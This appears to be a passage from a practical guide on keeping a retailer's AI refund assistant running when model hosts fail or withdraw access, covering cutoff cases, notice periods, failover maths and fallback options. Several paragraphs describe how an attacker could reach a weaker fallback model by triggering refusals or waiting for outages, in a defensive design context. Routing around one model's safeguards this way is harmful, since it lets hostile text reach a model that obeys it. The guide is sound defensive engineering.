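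A 10% error rate interrupts more conversations when each conversation needs several requests. If requests fail independently, 27% of three-request refund conversations will hit at least one error. If the application retries each failed request once, only 1% of requests fail twice, and the share of interrupted conversations falls to about 3%. Retries help less if the same fault affects both attempts.

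### Hosts that drop a customer

In June 2025, the code editor Windsurf, which Cognition later acquired, lost nearly all the capacity it bought directly from Anthropic for three Claude 3.x models. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says that Anthropic gave less than a week's notice and that Windsurf had been willing to pay for the capacity.

News had just emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025). Windsurf found some capacity at other hosts, removed the models from its free tier and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Users could also supply their own Anthropic keys. By mid-July, paying users had direct access to a newer model,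 Claude Sonnet 4.

Cursor also faced losing access to OpenAI's models after SpaceX bought it in August 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models on 12 November and to withhold new ones until then. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and that its contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. It gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for.

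OpenAI did not carry out the Cursor cutoff. It extended the deadline when the date arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

A change of owner, or even news of one, was enough to put either company at risk, even if it had done nothing wrong. A kitchenware shop should check its contract for the host's right to cancel and the notice period, although the shop is unlikely to be bought by its host's rival. It should ask for longer notice if it has any bargaining power.

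### How much notice a builder needs

Retirement is easier to plan for than a cutoff if the host announces the date well ahead. The retailer can work out the minimum notice it needs from the time it takes to replace a model. Suppose it spends a week adjusting the prompt and running its test suite, three days sending the new model copies of real messages, and 12 days trying it on a tenth of its traffic. The replacement takes 22 days if everything goes well, or 44 if the first candidate fails at the end and the retailer has to start again.

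| Case | Notice | Enough for a 22-day replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None | No |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Less than a week | No |
| Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days | Yes, even with one failed candidate |

Before signing up, the retailer should compare its host's current notice period with these 22 days. It can then add each snapshot's retirement date to its one-page inventory, with a reminder at least two months earlier. Keeping a second model tested at all times covers cases where the retailer gets no useful notice.

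### What a second host adds

NCSC and CISA call for failover, a planned switch to an alternative, in mission-critical systems. Without it, a system that relies on one host would lose access for about 44 hours a year if that host worked 99.5% of the time (8,760 hours × 0.005).

If two hosts fail independently, both are down for 8,760 × 0.005² hours, which is about 13 minutes. But some causes affect both hosts at once. If s is the share of each host's downtime that they have in common, the expected time without either is about

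8,760 × [su + ((1 − s)u)²]

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. With s = 0.1, the result is 8,760 × (0.0005 + 0.0045²), or 4.6 hours. Almost all of that comes from shared failures, so removing a common cause helps more than adding a third host that shares it.

The next table adds the retailer's 1,000 daily requests, spread evenly over the day. The last row assumes that the first host has 20 outages a year, 18 of them not shared, and that a staff member takes half an hour to notice each one and switch hosts by hand.

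| Arrangement | Hours without a model per year | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| One host | 43.8 | 1,825 |
| Two independent hosts, automatic switch | 0.2 | 9 |
| Two hosts with a tenth of outages shared, automatic switch | 4.6 | 190 |
| The same two hosts, switched by hand | 13.6 | 565 |

Two hosts may share a cloud provider, and a router or gateway in front of both is another shared point of failure. The hosts may also be subject to the same government. If a builder outside the United States relies on two American developers, a single American export control could cut off access to both.

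Yearly averages are also a poor guide to rare, long losses of access. The Fable order lasted 18 days, or 432 hours, which is about the total from ten years of ordinary outages at the assumed rate.

### Failover for the support assistant

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, warns coding teams about prompts, tools and tests that work with only one provider. For the retailer, preparing an alternative would involve these steps:

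1. The retailer chooses a model from a different developer, on a host that uses a different cloud provider. It creates a separate key with its own spending cap.
2. It keeps a separate numbered release for each model and runs the same test suite on both every month.
3. The application sends each message to the first host. If it receives a server error, or no reply within 20 seconds, it tries once more.
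4. If the second attempt fails, the application sends that message to the second host. After three such failures in a row, it sends all new conversations there for ten minutes, then tries the first host again with a single request.
5. If both hosts fail, the customer sees the contact form. Order pages and delivery tracking keep working.
6. The application alerts staff whenever it switches.

At 1,000 requests a day, a message arrives about every 86 seconds, so in a complete outage the application would take about four minutes to record three failures. Customers would still get answers during that time, up to 40 seconds late.

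Switching hosts mid-conversation could lead to a double payment. Suppose the application has refunded the $40 for the kettle, and the first host fails before the customer receives confirmation. The second model's input still contains an unanswered complaint, so it fills in the refund form again. The retailer's gate blocks the second payment, as long as the application records each refund before anything else happens.

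The rule for switching models also has to resist attack. If the application passed every message the first model refused to the second, an attacker could write messages that the second would accept. Only server errors and timeouts should cause a switch, while refusals and invalid forms go to staff. If the host rejects the key or reports that spending has reached its cap, someone should investigate immediately, because a thief may be using the key and an automatic switch without an alert would hide the theft.

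### The security cost of a second host

The second host needs its own API key and receives customers' messages and lists of their orders. If it handles traffic only during the 44 hours when the first host is down, it receives about 0.5% of the year's conversations. It receives half if the builder splits traffic evenly between the two hosts to keep both in use.

Data terms can differ even between models from one company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to bypass the safeguards. A retailer that had promised its customers zero retention would break that promise by switching to such a model, so it has to check each model's terms before making it a fallback.

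The two models' safeguards also need separate tests, since a prompt that keeps one model from obeying hostile text may not work on the other. An attacker who learns about the fallback can wait for an outage and then send messages that work on the weaker model. Hosts usually announce outages on a public page. The fallback therefore has to meet the same requirements for hostile text and private data as the main model, even if the retailer accepts slower or clumsier replies from it.

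For this retailer, a second host may not be worth the trouble. It would spare about 1,600 customers a year from using a contact form, but the retailer would have to vet another supplier, protect another key and test another model every month. A customer with a damaged kettle can wait two hours. The case for a second host is much stronger for a product whose customers cannot wait, or whose staff could not handle an 18-day backlog.

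### An open-weight model as the fallback

Running an open-weight model on the builder's own machines avoids exposing data to another party and removes the risk that a provider will withdraw the model. If the model is only a fallback, the server sits idle for most of the year but still needs updates and protection.

A small builder would probably have to run a smaller model. The refund tool's separated design makes that more realistic, because the reading model only has to choose an item and a reason from short lists. A small model might do that well enough, and the builder can use the test suite to check.

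For a cheaper version, the retailer can download the weights, test them once on a rented machine, and store them with the prompt and set-up instructions. Starting the model would take hours, which is too slow for most outages but quick enough for an 18-day suspension. The retailer would then have a new supplier, the owner of the rented machine.

| Fallback | Outage at the first host | Developer withdraws the model | New holder of data |
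|---|---|---|---|
| Older model at the same host | May fail too, as on 16 June | Works, as Opus 4.8 did | None |
| Same model through another cloud | May work | Fails, as at Amazon in June | The cloud company |
| Another developer's model | Works unless the cause is shared | Works | The second host |
| Open-weight model on the builder's machines | Works | Works | None |
| Contact form | Works | Works | None |

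### When to stop instead of switching

The retailer's refunds should fail closed and wait for staff if the fallback has not passed its latest hostile-text tests, or if the retailer has promised not to send customers' data to the second host. They should also wait if the cause of the problem might be an attack, for example when the first host starts reporting a model name the retailer did not request. Staff can still pay a delayed refund the next day, but a wrong refund is harder to recover.

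The same rule applies when the unavailable model is a safeguard. If a second model reviews each day's refunds and its host is down, the application should hold unusual refunds until the review can run. Paying them unreviewed would let an attacker get past the check by waiting for an outage.

Stopping the system is the more dangerous choice when people rely on it for protection. Security experts objected in an open letter that restricting Fable 5 put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. A company that uses a model to spot intruders would usually be better off with a weaker model than with none, as long as the weaker one can only raise alarms.

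A builder can make this choice separately for each function. During an outage, the retailer could let a less capable model answer questions about descaling a kettle, while refunds wait for staff. A customer who reports a burn from a kettle needs to reach a person quickly, so the contact form should show a telephone number that works without any model.
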